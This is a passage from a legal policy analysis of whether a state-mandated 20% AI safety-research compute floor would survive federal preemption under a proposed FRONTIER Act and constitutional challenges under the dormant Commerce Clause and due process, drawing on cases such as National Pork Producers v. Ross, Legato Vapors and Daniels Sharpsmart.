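This list does not include a duty to do research. The Supreme Court has read the phrase "with respect to" as limiting what a preemption clause covers. In 2013 it let a New Hampshire man sue a towing company that had disposed of his car, even though a federal statute overrode state laws on truckers' services "with respect to the transportation of property". The Court reasoned that the company had finished transporting the car before the dispute arose. Similarly, a 20% minimum concerns what a developer does with its chips, whether or not the developer tells anyone.

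The list covers the annual certificate, because a developer would have to tell the attorney general how much of its compute goes to safety research, which is information about its practices for reducing catastrophic risks. The three subjects consist entirely of disclosing, auditing and reporting, so the clause would override nothing if such duties weren't "substantive". That weakens the argument a state might make that filing a certificate is only a procedural duty.

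The bill would even more clearly override a requirement for an independent audit of the 20%. It covers outside checks on whether a developer obeys "any requirement relating to the development, training, evaluation, or release" of a model, if the requirement concerns catastrophic risk. That wording also slightly supports the floor, because it implies that developers may face such requirements, although it doesn't specify that states may impose them.

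So the act would block a state from requiring developers to publish their safety share, but would probably let a state set the share. It would also block the monthly compute reports in Becker's California bill and the independent checks on them, while the bill's cap on compute for self-improvement would have a good chance of surviving. New York's financial regulator could not require developers to report their safety share either.

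This odd result follows from how the sponsors chose what to preempt. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the act explains that the preemption "matches" the functions the federal government would take over, and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws it is aimed at. Neither those laws nor the act regulates research budgets, so the sponsors had no reason to include research budgets among the preempted subjects. If a state enacted a floor while the bill was pending, they could easily add them as a fourth.

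The word "new" could still cause trouble. California could argue that SB 53's obligations aren't new because developers have had to obey them since January 2026, and a state that enacted a floor before the act passed could make the same argument about its certificate. The sponsors' summary suggests otherwise, but courts give more weight to a statute's words than to such a summary.

The other is an exception for state rules on the use of AI, which applies only if "no substantive obligations are imposed on developers with respect to model development". The better reading is that this condition only limits the exception, though a developer might read it as a ban on all state rules for development. The act overrides a state rule outside the exception only if the rule also concerns one of the three subjects.

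### Enforcing a floor without reports

Without the certificate and the audit, the attorney general would have very little information about who was breaking the rule, and the fine needed to make companies comply would be much larger. In the earlier example, the fine had to exceed $1 for each missing dollar when the state caught half of all violations. If the state catches only one in ten, the fine must exceed $5 for each missing dollar. A company that fell $1.56 billion short, the earlier estimate for Anthropic, would have to face a fine of more than $7.8 billion.

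A state could recover some of the information in other ways. It could require developers to keep records of how they divide their compute without having to show them to anyone. If the attorney general sued, the state could obtain the records under the ordinary rules of evidence. An employee could provide the grounds for suing. State whistleblower laws would probably survive the act, because it covers disclosure by developers, not by their staff.

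Banking law offers a precedent for letting a state sue a company that it may not supervise. Federal law restricts inspections of national banks, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that New York's attorney general could not demand their lending records on his own authority, but could sue them for breaking state lending law and seek the records through the court. The FRONTIER Act might leave attorneys general with slightly more power than this, because it preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, including general powers to issue subpoenas.

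The federal reports would help only if they happened to cover the safety share. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the audit and incident reports that developers produce under the act, but neither kind of report has to mention the share. An auditor would check it only if the developer had written a share into its own safety framework.

Limiting the definition of safety research to catastrophic risks would make the floor more demanding, but it would also put the certificate clearly within the reach of the act, which overrides disclosure duties only where they concern catastrophic risks. A broader definition would give the certificate a somewhat better chance of surviving but would weaken the floor.

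A court would also have to decide whether the 20% duty could remain in force without the certificate. California courts ask, among other things, whether the legislature would have passed the rest of a law without the invalid part. A legislature could help by stating that it would have done so.

### Whether the 20% duty would conflict with the act

A federal statute can override a state law that its express preemption clause does not cover if the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. The Supreme Court applied that rule in the 2000 airbag case, even though the federal car safety statute had its own preemption clause and expressly preserved lawsuits under state law.

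A developer would argue that the FRONTIER Act leaves the choice of safety measures to companies and their auditors. The act's standard is an "acceptable" level of risk reduction, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a licensed auditor to assess whether they meet that standard. A company could satisfy its auditor by using 8% of its research compute for safety, but a state floor of 20% would still require another 12%. The developer would say the state was replacing a federal judgement about results with a quota.

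*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) gives the state a good answer. Federal rules let carmakers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for some rear seats. A family sued Mazda over a death in a seat with only a lap belt, and the Supreme Court allowed the claim. Regulators had offered the choice mainly because of cost, whereas in the airbag case they had wanted a mix of devices on the road. The FRONTIER Act contains no sign that Congress wants developers to devote different shares of compute to safety. The Act also displaces state law on only a short list of subjects, which suggests that Congress meant to leave other subjects alone.

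The 20% duty would therefore probably survive, but a regulation could change that. The act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days. If the under secretary wrote those rules to protect developers' freedom to move compute between safety and capability research as risks change, the floor would look much more like the lawsuit in the airbag case.

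The act's emergency power is a weaker ground for preemption. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding. The act makes this power the only way to restrict a model on those grounds, but that limit binds "any department, agency, officer, or employee of the United States, including the President" and does not mention states. A state floor also does not depend on finding that any model is an imminent danger.

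A developer could usually obey both an emergency order and the floor. Suppose a company plans to use 20 units of compute for safety research and 80 for capability research in a year. The secretary suspends its newest model, which stops 12 units of the safety work and 20 of the capability work. That leaves 8 units for safety and 60 for capability, a safety share of under 12%. The company could then move 5.6 units from capability research to safety research on other models, which would bring safety to 13.6 of the 68 units, or exactly 20%. If a federal order left the company no safety research to do, the order would override the state floor while it lasted.

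### What each side of the bargain wants

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want a single set of rules for reporting and auditing. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan promises developers "a single, clear national standard", and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasts the bill with a "fifty-state patchwork". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, calls the bill imperfect and only a first step, but wants something that can pass this Congress.

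Bullock makes a fuller case for a federal law. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. Bullock objects that officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes, and that the company got no due process. He also thinks the federal government needs to start building expertise before it faces harder decisions about AI.

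He doubts that states can do this work well. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency express power to write detailed rules for auditors. Because developers choose and pay their auditors, he expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. In California, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework he calls "barebones". These criticisms also apply to a research floor, which would need detailed rules about what counts as safety research and auditors willing to challenge how a company labels its work.

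Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which states give up transparency, audit and incident-reporting laws in exchange for strong federal versions. He opposed the June draft as written because it would also have blocked stronger state laws from 2027 through 2029, when he expects the risks to be greater and more obvious. He does not discuss a safety research floor, but it is the kind of law he wanted to leave possible. The FRONTIER Act, which the sponsors introduced after he wrote, comes close to the one-to-one preemption he would accept.

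Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would let Congress override less state law. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that obeying a federal rule should count as obeying a state rule only if the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects the public at least as well. States could still go further than the federal minimum. Since ARI does not propose a federal minimum for safety research, a state floor would remain fully in force, including its certificate and audits.

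Under ARI's plan, developers would also report every quarter how much of their research AI systems do by themselves, including the share of compute that goes to autonomous work in each category. One category covers safety, evaluation and oversight. The reports would leave out research that people direct, so they would not show a developer's total safety share. But companies would have to sort their compute by purpose, as they would under a floor.

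The texts would affect the illustrative floor as follows:

| | 20% duty | Certificate and audits | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium, House version | Blocked | Blocked | 10 years |
| Great American AI Act draft | Blocked | Blocked | 3 years |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably survives | Blocked | No end date |
| ARI's proposal | Survives | Survives | 9 years |

The largest developers want a federal law too. ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for one.

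Other critics reject the trade. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, objects in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Haworth means a minimum level of protection in general, but the criticism also fits a research floor, because the draft would have prevented states from setting a minimum without setting a federal one. The FRONTIER Act would do less damage, but supporters of a research floor would still give up the reports and audits that make it enforceable.

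That supporter would get little safety research in return. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed auditor could recommend that a very large developer do more safety research. The developer would have to explain its response, but the act sets no fine for rejecting the advice. If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The supporter would get more from a bill that added the safety share to the topics every federal framework must cover and expressly allowed states to set a minimum. Federal auditors would then produce the figures, and states could decide whether to act on them.

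### Prospects in Congress

The moratorium failed in its 2025 form, and the Great American AI Act remains a discussion draft, so the FRONTIER Act is the only one of the three still formally before Congress. In September, the legislation tracker LegiScan listed it in *US HB9925* as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the science committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by September 17. The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have passed either chamber since.

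Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 expires, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. They could try to attach the text to a larger bill in the last weeks, as House leaders tried to do with preemption in 2025. As a separate bill, it would need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, which in practice requires support from both parties.

Party control is a poor guide to the bill's chances, since three Republicans and three Democrats backed both it and the earlier draft. When the draft came out, many observers expected it to fail in committee or on the House floor because parts of the industry and some members of Congress opposed it, including leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's analysis, *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Narrowing the preemption answered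 some objections, but it may have made the bill less attractive to members who didn't want states to regulate AI development at all.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a House seat in the November midterms and may have to vote on a bill to override that law. Given his past statements, he may well support a federal law but oppose limits on what states can add to it.

A state that enacted a floor early in 2027 would probably be acting before Congress had decided whether to override such laws, but acting first would not protect the floor. The June draft would have ended both existing and future state laws on AI development, and the FRONTIER Act bars states from enforcing covered duties as well as adopting them. A developer facing a 20% minimum would also have a strong reason to lobby for broader preemption than the FRONTIER Act now contains.

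## Whether a floor unlawfully regulates conduct in other states

If Congress passes nothing, a developer challenging a floor will have to rely on the Constitution. Its most obvious argument would be that the floor regulates research in other states, because both versions of the illustrative floor count a company's chips wherever they are. Courts accept that state laws often affect conduct in other states, but they have repeatedly stopped states from controlling that conduct directly. The legislature's wording of the duty therefore matters a great deal.

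### What the pork decision settled

The leading decision is the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In 2018 about 63% of California's voters backed a ban on selling pork in the state if it came from breeding pigs without enough room to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs and turn around. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost would fall first on producers elsewhere. Two farm groups estimated that complying would raise farmers' costs by 9.2%. They accepted that the ban treated California farmers no better than outsiders, but argued that the Constitution almost always forbids a state law whose practical effect is to control commerce in other states.

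All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, pointed out that many state laws, perhaps most, change behaviour elsewhere. A state's income tax can drive a company to move away, and its environmental rules can determine where a company builds a factory. The farm groups had relied on three older cases, but he read all three as being about states that manipulated prices to protect local business:

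- In *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935), New York kept out milk from other states unless the farmers had received New York's minimum price, which cancelled the advantage of cheaper farms.
- In *Brown-Forman Distillers v. New York State Liquor Authority* (1986), New York made distillers affirm every month that their prices there were no higher than in other states.
- *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989) is the Connecticut beer case, which involved a similar promise.

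These cases are still good law, but they would not help a developer much, because a floor does not set prices or give local developers an advantage over outsiders.

Gorsuch accepted, however, that a state's authority has limits and that courts must sometimes decide where they lie. For example, a state may not prosecute another state's citizen for something done elsewhere that neither caused harm inside the state nor was meant to. In a footnote, he distinguished a 1982 case about an Illinois takeover law that directly regulated deals between people with no connection to Illinois. He noted that such a law might violate "the Constitution's horizontal separation of powers", meaning the limits that equal states place on one another.

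No clause of the Constitution uses that phrase, and a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, asks which provision could support it. Frazier, writing in The Regulatory Review, derives a ban on extraterritorial laws from several clauses together but concedes there is little consensus on its source. Joondeph (2024), in *The “Horizontal Separation of Powers” After National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, expects such questions to become more important as states fight over abortion, guns and climate change. The rule that determines whether a floor is constitutional may therefore come from an abortion case, in which California could argue for strict limits on what states can do outside their borders.

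Rubenstein thinks the pork decision removed what would have been a "formidable constraint" on state AI laws. He is right about laws that only have side effects in other states. But on a16z's podcast, the appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina distinguished between selling pork and raising pigs. California's law prohibited certain sales in California, so an Iowa farmer could break it by selling pork in Los Angeles. If the law had instead prohibited raising pigs cruelly anywhere if their meat later reached California, the farmer could have broken it by putting a pig in a crate in Iowa. Mezzina thinks the second kind of law still raises serious constitutional questions, and a floor could take either form.

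### The appeals court decisions closest to a floor

A 2015 Indiana law required a permit for any manufacturer whose e-cigarette liquids were sold in the state, even if its factory was in another state. To get one, the manufacturer had to mix and bottle in a "clean room" that met Indiana's rules for commercial kitchens, including those for sinks and cleaning products. It also had to film the premises around the clock and sign a five-year contract with a security firm that employed a certified technician for rolling steel fire doors. Only one security firm in the country qualified, and it was in Indiana. More than 100 manufacturers had sold in the state before the law, and six remained afterwards.

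The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, suspected favouritism, but its ruling didn't depend on it. Judge Hamilton explained in *Legato Vapors, LLC v. David Cook* (2017) that Indiana could not directly regulate factories in other states, even as a condition of selling in Indiana. The state could still require child-proof packaging, set purity standards for the liquids sold there, and apply the factory rules to plants inside Indiana.

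Hamilton relied partly on a 1995 decision in which the Seventh Circuit also struck down a state law. Wisconsin had closed its landfills to certain waste unless it came from a community with a recycling programme that met Wisconsin's standards. For an Illinois town to use the landfills, everyone in it would have had to recycle Wisconsin's way, including people whose own rubbish never went there.

California lost a similar case over medical waste. Daniels Sharpsmart collected used needles and other waste at a plant in Fresno, under a California permit, and shipped it out of state because no incinerator in California could take it. In 2014 the company began sending waste to Kentucky and Indiana, where other treatment methods were legal and cheaper. California insisted on incineration and imposed a $618,000 penalty. In *Daniels Sharpsmart v. Smith*, Judge Fernandez (2018) wrote for the Ninth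 Circuit, which covers California, that the company would probably win. California's connection to the company through the plant and the permit did not give the state power to control disposal in Kentucky.

The other two cases concern drug prices. Maryland banned price gouging on generic drugs, and in 2018 the Fourth Circuit ruled in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Frosh* that the state was regulating sales that took place entirely outside Maryland. The Eighth Circuit's *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025) reached the same result for Minnesota. Manatt's *Appeals Court Enjoins Minnesota Generics Pricing Law* explains that Minnesota's law covered drugs delivered to consumers in the state but regulated only the manufacturers. If a New Jersey manufacturer sold pills to an Ohio wholesaler that later shipped them to Minneapolis, Minnesota would be limiting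 the price the wholesaler paid the manufacturer.

Minnesota argued that *Pork Producers* had ended this line of cases. The appeals court disagreed, and added that a state law can be invalid for controlling prices in other states even if it doesn't discriminate. The O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing* calls this one of the first major appellate rulings on the subject since *Pork Producers*. The case ended in November 2025 with a final judgment that both sides agreed to, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025).

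Judges do not all read the pork decision this way. The Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices* (August 2026) cites a 2025 ruling in which a federal judge refused to block a similar Illinois law, on the ground that the drug makers' extraterritoriality claim would probably fail. The drug makers appealed to the Seventh Circuit. In a February 2026 brief, *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Kwame Raoul*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the court to hold the Illinois law unconstitutional. The Seventh Circuit had apparently not ruled by early December, but its decision could show how much of *Legato Vapors* it still accepts. Courthouse News reports that a lawyer challenging a Missouri law on discounted drugs has asked the Eighth Circuit to apply the Minnesota ruling to that law, arguing partly that Missouri was regulating manufacturers.

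The drug cases are the most secure precedents, because *Pork Producers* cited *Frosh* as a correct reading of the old price cases. They are also the least similar to a floor, which doesn't control prices. *Legato Vapors* and *Daniels Sharpsmart* are much more similar, but they predate *Pork Producers*, and both quote the broad language about "practical effect" that the Supreme Court later narrowed. Their results may well survive, because Indiana and California were directly controlling work in other states, and the Supreme Court didn't decide whether a state may do that. Trial judges in the two circuits will probably keep following them until a higher court rules otherwise.

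So a floor's prospects also depend on which state enacts it. California would have to deal with *Daniels Sharpsmart*, and Illinois with *Legato Vapors*. In 2001 the Second Circuit, which covers Vermont and New York, upheld a Vermont law requiring labels on light bulbs that contain mercury, even though manufacturers might have had to change their production lines or stop selling in Vermont. Requiring a label is a much smaller demand than requiring a company to devote a fifth of its research to safety, but the decision gives those two states a better starting point.

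### Decisions in San Francisco and chips in Texas

Suppose a developer's managers in San Francisco decide how to divide its compute, and its engineers there run experiments on chips in Texas. Under the home-state version, California would argue that it is regulating managers and engineers in California. The developer would reply that California is regulating a data centre in Texas, because the work done on those chips determines whether the company has met the 20% minimum.

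*Daniels Sharpsmart* is the developer's best precedent. That company also had a base in California, from which it sent medical waste to other states for treatment, and California's authority over the base didn't extend to the treatment. But Fernandez stressed that nothing suggested the disposal had any effect in California. The waste never came back, whereas the results of an experiment in Texas return to the engineers who ordered it, usually within seconds, and shape models that Californians use. California was also overriding Kentucky's and Indiana's own rules for treating medical waste, but no state is known to have a rule for how developers divide their research compute.

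A 2015 Ninth Circuit decision is harder for California to explain away. A state law required California residents who resold an artist's work to pay the artist a royalty, even if the sale took place in New York. The court found it easy to strike down the law for sales in other states. The law would have failed for those sales even if the collector had decided to sell while at home in Los Angeles. California's best answer is that a sale in New York involves other people, such as the buyer and the auction house, whereas a floor would govern how one company uses its own resources and wouldn't set the terms of its contracts with anyone in Texas.

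States do have some power over their own people outside their borders. In 1941 the Supreme Court let Florida punish a Florida man for using banned diving equipment to collect sponges in the Gulf of Mexico, even if he had been outside the state's waters. But unlike the open sea, a data centre in Texas is governed by another state.

California could avoid the problem by counting only chips in California, but the law would achieve almost nothing. Suppose a developer has 10 units of research compute in California and 90 in Texas, and uses 6 of the 100 for safety research. Suppose also that the floor requires 2 of the 10 California units to go to safety research. The developer could do 2 of its existing 6 units of safety research in California, move the same amount of capability research to Texas, and do no more safety research than before.

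It would be better to count all the research that staff in California direct, wherever the chips are. If they direct 80 of the company's 100 units, the floor would require 16 units of safety research. A developer can move an experiment to another state in moments, but to escape this rule it would have to move its researchers. The law would govern work that people do in California, which states ordinarily regulate. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for an industry group, says states are on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI that companies develop inside the state.

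With that wording, California would probably win, though challengers would have a serious argument under *Daniels Sharpsmart*. The state's chances would be worse if the statute applied to any developer with an office in California. On the a16z podcast, Allon Kedem, another appellate lawyer, warned that a law remains vulnerable if a state uses a company's registration or employees there as a "hook" for regulating what the company does elsewhere.

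### Selling a model in Vermont

The market-state version has a weaker connection to the research, because it depends only on where the developer's customers are. Vermont could write the law in two ways. The first would require every developer that offers a model in Vermont to devote 20% of its research compute to safety. A developer would then break Vermont's law through its choice of experiments in San Francisco or Texas, just as Mezzina's imaginary farmer would break California's by crating a pig in Iowa. Arnold & Porter think that a law could be vulnerable if, for example, North Dakota used its interest in safe AI to regulate AI development everywhere. Vermont's requirement would probably fail for the same reason.

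Or Vermont could bar a developer from selling access to a model in Vermont unless it had met the 20% minimum in the previous year. This version is much closer to California's pork law, because a developer that fell short of the minimum would break the law only by selling in Vermont. In the pork case, the Supreme Court began from the premise that companies selling in several states "must normally comply with the laws of those various States".

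The change of wording may not be enough, however. Indiana also made its factory rules a condition of selling in Indiana, and it lost in court. One way to reconcile that case with the pork decision is to look at how closely the condition is tied to the product sold in the state. California's rule applied only to pigs whose meat was sold in California, so a farmer could give those pigs more room and still keep others in crates for customers in Ohio. Indiana's rules governed the manufacturer's whole plant and even its contract with a security firm. Wisconsin's landfill law covered everyone in a town, including people who sent no waste to Wisconsin.

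A floor is more like the landfill law. It would count every experiment the company runs, including work on models it never offers in Vermont. The equivalent for pork would be a ban on sales by any company that keeps even one pig in a crate, wherever that pig's meat is sold. The justices didn't consider a law like that.

Vermont could answer that experiments are harder to separate from in-state sales than pigs are. A failed experiment in March may change how the company trains the model it sells in October, so the whole research programme helps to determine what Vermonters buy. Vermont could add that a dangerous model might harm its residents even if it were never sold, for example if someone stole it. But this second argument would apply equally to a developer with no customers in Vermont, which makes the condition on sales look like an excuse for regulating laboratories.

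A narrower law could require that 20% of the compute behind each model sold in Vermont had gone to safety research on that model. If a developer used 50 of its 100 units of compute for models it sells in Vermont, it would owe 10 units of safety research instead of 20. This law would resemble the pork law much more closely. But companies share experiments between models, so a developer could label its capability research as work for a model it doesn't sell in Vermont.

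In *Legato Vapors*, Indiana insisted that it couldn't control the quality of the liquids without controlling how manufacturers made them, but it offered no evidence. Hamilton allowed in a footnote that a law regulating out-of-state manufacturing in this way might survive if the state could show that no less intrusive measure would work. A state defending a floor might be able to show this, since nobody has a fully reliable test for whether a very capable model is safe. It would still have to explain why requiring developers to devote a share of their compute to safety research would protect its residents better than stricter testing of the models they use.

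Even if Vermont wrote its law as a ban on sales, it would be hard to predict how a court would rule. The law seems more likely to be upheld in the Second Circuit than in the Seventh.

### What geofencing can and cannot do

Geofencing, which means adapting an online service to each user's location, has helped some state internet laws survive legal challenges. Mezzina gives the example of a lawsuit over a California law that required CNN to caption the videos on its website. CNN objected that California would be regulating the site for the whole country. The objection failed because CNN could detect visitors from California and show captions only to them.

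The essay on the Harvard Law Review's website supports this reasoning with a 2025 free speech case. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that required some pornography websites to check their visitors' ages, and recognised that the internet had changed greatly since its decisions of the 1990s and early 2000s. According to the essay, judges in commerce cases will probably look for concrete evidence that a company can't adapt its service to each state.

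A developer can use geofencing to withhold a model from Vermont. That helps Vermont's case, because a developer that sells there has chosen to and could leave. Some Vermont users will disguise their location, so the law should excuse a company that makes a reasonable effort to block them. Otherwise a developer could break the law after doing its best to stay out of the state, the situation Mezzina thinks will concern judges most.

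But a developer can't use geofencing to divide its research budget by state. Vermont's share by population would be about 0.2% of the developer's research compute, so a floor of one-fifth of that share would require only 0.04% of the total to go to safety research. The other 99.8% would be exempt but would still help build the model that Vermonters use, so the law would accomplish almost nothing.

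A developer must therefore change its research for everyone or leave Vermont. Pork producers could instead produce separately for one state. Arnold & Porter advise that companies have a better chance against state laws when they can't separate production this way, though the firm makes that point mainly about Pike balancing. On extraterritoriality, the lack of that option makes Vermont's law harder to describe as a rule about local sales, but it doesn't prove that Vermont is controlling conduct elsewhere, since the developer can still leave.

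### Due process

A developer could also rely on the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which stops a state from punishing someone over a matter that has no real connection to the state. William Jay, the third lawyer on the a16z podcast, imagines Idaho fining anyone who travels from Virginia to England, drinks a pint and eats cheese. Idaho has nothing to do with the trip, so the fine would be unconstitutional even if it had no effect on commerce. This argument could matter more if the justices continue to narrow the dormant Commerce Clause.

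The Supreme Court applied the principle in 1985 to a lawsuit over late royalty payments for natural gas. A Kansas court had applied Kansas law to every claim, although more than 99% of the gas leases and about 97% of the owners had no apparent connection to Kansas. The Supreme Court ruled that Kansas needed significant contacts with each claim, so that applying its law would not be arbitrary or unfair.

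The home-state version should pass this test easily, because the managers who decide how compute is divided work in the state. If Vermont adopted the market-state version, it would have a weaker connection to the conduct. The developer sells to people there, and an unsafe model could hurt them. The developer would reply that selling in Vermont lets the state regulate the sales, but does not connect it to experiments on unreleased models in Texas.

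Vermont could cite an old rule that lets a state punish acts committed elsewhere if they were intended to harm people in the state and did harm them. A shortage of safety research doesn't fit that rule well, because the developer doesn't intend to hurt anyone and the harm may never happen. A legislature would need evidence of a serious risk to its own residents. That evidence would also be the best way to distinguish *Daniels Sharpsmart*.

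Due process creates a bigger problem for the penalty. In the early 1990s an Alabama doctor discovered that BMW had repainted his new car without telling him. A jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages, apparently by multiplying the $4,000 his car had lost in value by about 1,000 similar cars sold across the country. Alabama's highest court cut the award to $2 million, and the US Supreme Court threw out the reduced award in 1996, partly because Alabama couldn't punish BMW for sales in other states that were legal there and didn't affect Alabamians.

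A fine for every dollar of missing safety compute would be calculated in a similar way, since it would be based on the company's research across the country. In the earlier estimate, Anthropic would have to redirect about $1.56 billion a year to reach 20%. If a court limited each state's fine to its share of the US population, Vermont could collect about $3 million and California about $187 million, and neither sum would make the company comply. California would have a good argument against this limit under the home-state version, because the managers made the whole decision there. Vermont would do better to enforce its law with a court order against further sales in the state. The developer would lose its Vermont customers but wouldn't be punished for anything done elsewhere.

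### Drafting a floor to stay within the state's reach

The illustrative floor's 20% clause doesn't mention any state. Kedem notes that judges sometimes read a local limit into such a law in order to save it. But a judge would have to guess whether the legislature meant to cover local laboratories, local sales or both, so the statute should specify. A home-state clause might read:

> A large frontier developer shall ensure that at least 20% of the research compute directed by its staff in this state in each calendar year goes to safety research.

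A market-state clause might read:

> A large frontier developer may not sell access to a frontier model to a customer in this state unless at least 20% of its research compute in the previous calendar year went to safety research.

California could enact both and provide that each stands if a court strikes down the other. The sales clause should cover only what the developer itself sells to people in the state. If it also covered models that reached California through a reseller in Seattle, the developer could invoke the Minnesota drug case, where the state regulated a manufacturer because of what a wholesaler did later. A state also should not bar a developer from releasing a model outside the state until the developer has filed its certificate. Jay objects to this even for simple disclosure laws, because a company would need one state's permission to do business in the others.

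Auditors should work from records at the developer's offices in the state, or from copies that it sends there. In *Legato Vapors* the court also rejected on-site inspections of out-of-state factories where they served to enforce Indiana's invalid rules. If California sent an inspector to a data centre in Texas, the developer could cite the visit in court as an example of California regulating conduct in another state. The auditor could get most of the same information from logs showing which job ran on which chips.

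A conflict between states would be harder to avoid. Hamilton treated the mere risk of inconsistent rules as a point against Indiana, and he thought the risk was greater in a new industry because more states were likely to pass laws. If Texas capped safety research at 10% of the research compute in its data centres, a developer with 90 of its 100 units of research compute there could use at most 9 of them for safety. Even if it used all 10 of its other units for safety, it would reach only 19 and break California's law.

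California could excuse a developer from any part of the 20% that another state's law made impossible. In this example the excuse would cover only one unit, and it would give California a good answer to the claim that companies can't obey both states. But it would also let Texas weaken California's floor. If Texas banned any safety research that a company did only to satisfy another state's minimum, the excuse could cover almost all the research the developer would otherwise have had to add. Developers would then have good reason to ask Texas for such a law.

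## Whether the burden on interstate commerce would outweigh the local benefit

A developer that couldn't show that a research minimum regulates conduct in other states could still argue that it burdens interstate commerce too much. Under Pike balancing, the developer would have to show that the burden is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Because the excess must be clear, a law survives if its burdens and benefits are roughly equal or if nobody can tell which are larger. The burden a court will tolerate also depends on the kind of local interest, and on whether the state could serve it as well with less effect on interstate trade.

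### How the justices voted on balancing

The farm groups in *Pork Producers* also made a Pike claim. They lost it five to four, but the five justices in the majority didn't agree on the reason:

| Justices | Could a court weigh this law's costs against its benefits? | Did the farm groups allege a substantial burden? | Vote on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss |
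| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send back to the appeals court |

Six justices thought courts could weigh the burden against the local benefit, and five thought the farm groups had alleged a substantial burden. The claim failed because only four justices held both views.

Justice Gorsuch doubted that a judge could compare farmers' costs with voters' moral objections to cruelty. He quoted Justice Scalia, who had likened such balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Justice Barrett agreed that the costs and benefits of that law could not be compared, but she wrote that she would have let the claim proceed if they could.

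Courts may therefore be more willing to weigh burdens against benefits for a safety law than for a cruelty law. The benefit of a floor would be fewer deaths and less damage, which courts often compare with money. If Barrett saw it that way and found the burden as widespread as in the pork case, five of the justices who decided that case would be willing to weigh the floor's burden against its benefit. Vermont could try to avoid this by presenting its floor as a moral choice not to buy from reckless companies, but it would then lose some of the deference that courts give to safety laws.

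Lower courts also have to work out which of the justices' reasons binds them. Four justices concluded that the farm groups had shown no substantial burden, and Justice Kavanaugh considered that view controlling. Justice Gorsuch answered that the result depended equally on both grounds. Legal Planet's *Has the Supreme Court Declared Open Season on Interstate Commerce* (2023), a post on an environmental law blog, describes the status of the Pike rule as unclear.

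### What counts as a substantial burden

The four justices who saw no substantial burden relied on a 1978 case about petrol stations. Maryland had barred oil producers from running them, and since the state had no oil producers of its own, the ban affected only out-of-state companies. The Supreme Court upheld it because other out-of-state chains could take over the business. It reasoned that the Commerce Clause protects the interstate market, not particular companies or their preferred methods of operation. A state defending a research minimum would likewise argue that a developer that refused to comply would lose customers to developers that did, and the interstate market would continue.

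Chief Justice Roberts distinguished the cost of complying from wider harm to the market. In the pork case, he thought the farm groups had plausibly alleged that California's rules would reach even farmers who didn't want to sell there. A research minimum that bound only developers selling in the state wouldn't do that, but it could still cause wider harm. If a developer slowed its capability research to comply with a Vermont law, customers in Ohio would wait longer for better models.

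The Ninth Circuit's ruling on California's pork law is a helpful precedent for the state. The court held that higher compliance costs alone are not a significant burden on interstate commerce. The Supreme Court upheld the result, but no majority adopted that reasoning.

A majority of the Supreme Court agreed that Pike is mainly a way to detect hidden discrimination or to protect interstate transport. A neutral minimum for safety research raises neither problem. The Court left the "courtroom door open" for challenges to other laws, but it recommended extreme caution and counted only a few cases in which it had struck down a law that seemed genuinely neutral.

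### Iowa's trucks

In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways Corp* (1981), the Supreme Court struck down an Iowa safety law that generally banned 65-foot trucks pulling two trailers. No other state in the West or Midwest had such a ban. Trucking companies had to use smaller trucks, haul the two trailers across Iowa separately, or drive around the state, which cost them about $12.6 million a year.

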